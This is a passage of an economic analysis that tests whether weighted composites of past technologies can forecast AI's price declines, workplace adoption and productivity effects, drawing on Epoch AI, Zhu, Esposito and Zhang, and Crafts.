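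Other studies that hold performance fixed also find very fast declines, but their estimates differ. An earlier estimate by Epoch AI ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites research in which the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.2-fold on another. Even a 3.2-fold annual decline is faster than any of Roodman and Bye's historical comparisons.

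A broader price index gives a very different result. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) combined 21,024 advertised prices with a scale of model capability estimated from benchmark scores to build a hedonic index, which estimates how the price of a token changes when capability stays constant. From January 2025 to July 2026, the index fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval of roughly 10% to 59%. Tracking each model's own price over time shows a fall of only 7% a year, because most of the improvement comes from new models that cost about as much as the ones they surpass.

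The table compares these rates. Zhu describes the OECD index as falling about 80% between March 2023 and January 2025, and the table shows this fall as a yearly rate.

| What the price measures | Fall per year | Equivalent yearly factor |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest way to reach a given AI benchmark score | 92% | 13 |
| The same, two years after a model first reached the score | 79% | 4.7 |
| OECD index of AI model prices | 58% | 2.4 |
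| DNA sequencing | 47% | 1.9 |
| AI tokens at constant capability (Zhu's index) | 40% | 1.7 |
| Compute | 35% | 1.5 |
| Lithium batteries | 13% | 1.15 |
| Electricity, century to 1973 | 5% | 1.05 |

By Zhu's central estimate, AI is inside the donors' range. A mixture of about 40% DNA sequencing and 60% compute would reproduce it.

The 13-fold and 1.7-fold rates can both be right because they measure different things. Epoch AI follows the cheapest model that can reach a given score, while Zhu's index covers models across the whole market. Epoch AI also measures the cost of answering a question, which depends on how many tokens a model uses. The two also cover different periods, and Zhu's index did not fall between January and July 2026.

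Zhu also tried to measure the price of a completed task, but the data were insufficient to establish a decline or to refute Epoch AI's figure. The token counts came from a single measurement in mid-2026, and the series covered only 14 of the 87 models that set Epoch AI's lowest costs.

Zhu's estimate of how fast quality-adjusted prices are falling is sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. Six of the ten benchmarks that anchor the capability scale showed signs that models may have seen the questions in training. Removing those six left the ranking of models almost unchanged (a correlation of 0.998), but two of Zhu's three methods then gave a much slower price decline, with the yearly logarithmic rate lower by 0.40 to 0.51. The main estimate is 0.51. A forecaster can therefore be fairly confident about which models are better and still have a poor estimate of the price decline.

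A measure like Epoch AI's suits forecasts of what a fixed task will cost using the cheapest adequate model, but a composite of past technologies will fall far too slowly to match it. Zhu's index is better suited to forecasts of average advertised prices, and a composite is at least possible for those.

### Use at work

AI is much closer to the donors on adoption. Counting from the first usable product, as Esposito and Zhang do, AI was seven and a half years old in August 2026, when 40.5% of workers used it. At the same age the internet had reached 42% of workers and computers about 26%. Weights of about 0.9 on the internet and 0.1 on computers reproduce AI's figure:

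0.9 × 42% + 0.1 × 26% ≈ 40.5%

Three months earlier, no weighted average of the donors could have matched AI, because the May 2026 survey put AI use at 45%, above both donors. A single quarter's reading then moved AI inside their range. AI is also level with the fastest donor in the figures for homes. Esposito and Zhang report that 39–45% of adults used generative AI when the technology was five and six years old. Home internet access reached that level in five years, computer ownership in 22 and electricity in 26.

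The choice of starting date affects the comparison more than the choice of survey. By August 2026, ChatGPT had been available for three years and nine months. After the same length of time, the internet had reached about 22% of workers, counting from 1995, and computers had reached about 27%, counting from the release of the IBM PC in 1981. Measured this way, AI adoption is well above both, so no weighted average of the two can match it.

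Even when the match works, the donors' data soon run out. Esposito and Zhang's last figure for the internet at work is from 2003, when it was eight years old by their count. A composite that gives it a weight of 0.9 has data for only another half-year, so a forecaster would need to find a longer series or fit a curve.

Adoption still suits composites better than price does. Adoption shares lie between 0% and 100%, and successful donors have already passed through most of the levels that AI might reach in the next few years, although AI may reach them faster or slower than any donor did. Prices can keep halving without a comparable limit, and a rapid fall in price need not speed up adoption to the same extent. A composite may therefore give a reasonable forecast of how many workers will use AI but a useless one of what a given level of performance will cost, so forecasters need to check the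 donors' range separately for each outcome.

### Effects on growth and work

Governments and companies often want to know how much AI will raise productivity or change employment. The datasets say almost nothing about this, because they record the technology and not its effects. For productivity, the main historical evidence comes from growth accounting, which divides economic growth among its sources. A technology's contribution to growth in output per hour is roughly:

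contribution = s × growth in equipment per hour + v × growth in efficiency

The first term covers the use of more equipment, such as steam engines or computers, and s is the share of national income that goes to the equipment's owners. The second covers improvements in the industries that make or depend on the technology, and v is their weight in the economy. If those industries become 10% more efficient each year, they add 0.1 percentage points to growth if their weight is 1%, and 1 percentage point if it is 10%.

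The economic historian Nicholas Crafts applied this method to three general purpose technologies. *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (Crafts 2001) covers steam in Britain, and electricity and information technology in the United States. *Steam as a general purpose technology* (Crafts 2004) follows steam further into the nineteenth century. The table adds each technology's age, counted from James Watt's 1769 patent for steam, the first power stations in 1882 for electricity, and the microprocessor in 1971 for information technology.

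| Technology | Period in the 2001 comparison | Age in those years | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam | 1780–1860 | 11–91 | Little effect before 1830, with a peak about a century after Watt's invention |
| Electricity | 1899–1929 | 17–47 | Large effect after a substantial delay |
| Information technology | 1974–2000 | 3–29 | Already relatively large before 1995 |

The finding for electricity comes from Crafts's *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology* (2021). Steam's effect on yearly growth was modest compared with that of information technology, and Crafts thought further measurement was unlikely to overturn this conclusion. The IMF (2025) attributes the delay to the small size of the steam-powered industries, which is the effect of a low v. It adds that factories and offices had to reorganise before they could gain much from a new technology.

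These three accounts make a very small donor pool. The only ages that all three cover are 17 to 29, and AI is younger than 17 even counting from AlexNet in 2012. Between ages 17 and 29, steam had almost no effect on growth, while information technology already had a substantial one, so the forecast would depend largely on how the technologies were weighted. A test on past data would have to predict each technology from only the other two.

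Records of employment are also sparse. Esposito and Zhang use Census data to follow new firms during the spread of computers, and find that firms that entered in 1978 or later provided 42% of payroll jobs by 1998. They also cite research on new kinds of work, which found that job titles added during the 1980s accounted for 3.8% of labour in 1990, and titles added during the 1990s accounted for 11.4% in 2000. The corresponding shares for the electricity era are 9.7% in 1940 and 26.7% in 1950, but the 1950 figure is partly the result of a reorganised index of job titles. All these figures describe the whole economy in each period, so they don't isolate the effect of computers or electricity.

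Military and political effects are even harder to put into a composite. Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, uses examples such as electricity and the digital computer to argue that general purpose technologies usually transform these areas too, gradually and at different times. This is a useful general expectation, but it doesn't give forecasters any numbers to average.

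### When a technology speeds up its own development

AI can help researchers design and program better AI, much as engineers have long used computers to design the next generation of computers. No dataset records how much of a technology's improvement came from its own use, so a forecaster cannot choose donors that resemble AI in this respect.

The omission matters because a weighted average of constant yearly rates is itself a constant rate. Suppose AI improves by 30% in its first year, and its help with research raises that rate by a tenth every year, to 33% in the second year and 36.3% in the third. After ten years, AI has improved 48-fold. A composite that improves by a constant 30% matches the first year but predicts only a 14-fold improvement. Averaging the donors' levels instead of their rates lets the composite accelerate, but it can never improve faster than the fastest donor at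 the time.

Crafts (2021) argues that the essence of the First Industrial Revolution was the "invention of a new method of invention", rather than rapid short-term productivity growth. If AI changes research in a similar way, its closest precedent may be a change in how people made discoveries. The donor pools don't include changes of this kind because they contain only products and processes.

### Whether a rough pool is still better than one analogy

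Some published comparisons of AI with several past technologies do not combine those technologies into a composite. Esposito and Zhang align electricity, computers, the internet and AI by age, but do not weight the older technologies to produce a forecast. Roodman and Bye compare AI with each technology separately. Neither made a composite forecast of AI that we could now check for accuracy.

Defenders of composites can reply that a single analogy has the same gaps. Someone who compares AI only with the internet also relies on a technology that succeeded and has incomplete early records, and may have picked it because it supports a conclusion they already held. A composite at least shows which donors and weights were chosen, so others can change them. Averaging several precedents also reduced the errors in the test on consumer electronics.

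How much averaging helps depends on whether the donors' errors are independent or shared. If each donor has an independent error of typical size σ and all of them share an error b, the typical error of an average of n donors is:

√(b² + σ²/n)

Suppose σ is 15 years and b is 5 years. One donor gives a typical error of about 16 years, and five donors reduce it to about 8. If b is 20 years instead, the error falls only from 25 years to 21. Adding donors cannot remove an error they all share, such as the error from leaving out failures.

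The defenders' argument is fairly strong for use at work, where the internet and computers differ widely and AI is near or between them by at least one reasonable measure. It fails for the cost of reaching a benchmark score, because every donor's costs fell too slowly. An equal mixture of Roodman and Bye's four historical technologies gives a 1.4-fold fall a year, which is even further from AI's 13-fold fall than DNA sequencing alone.
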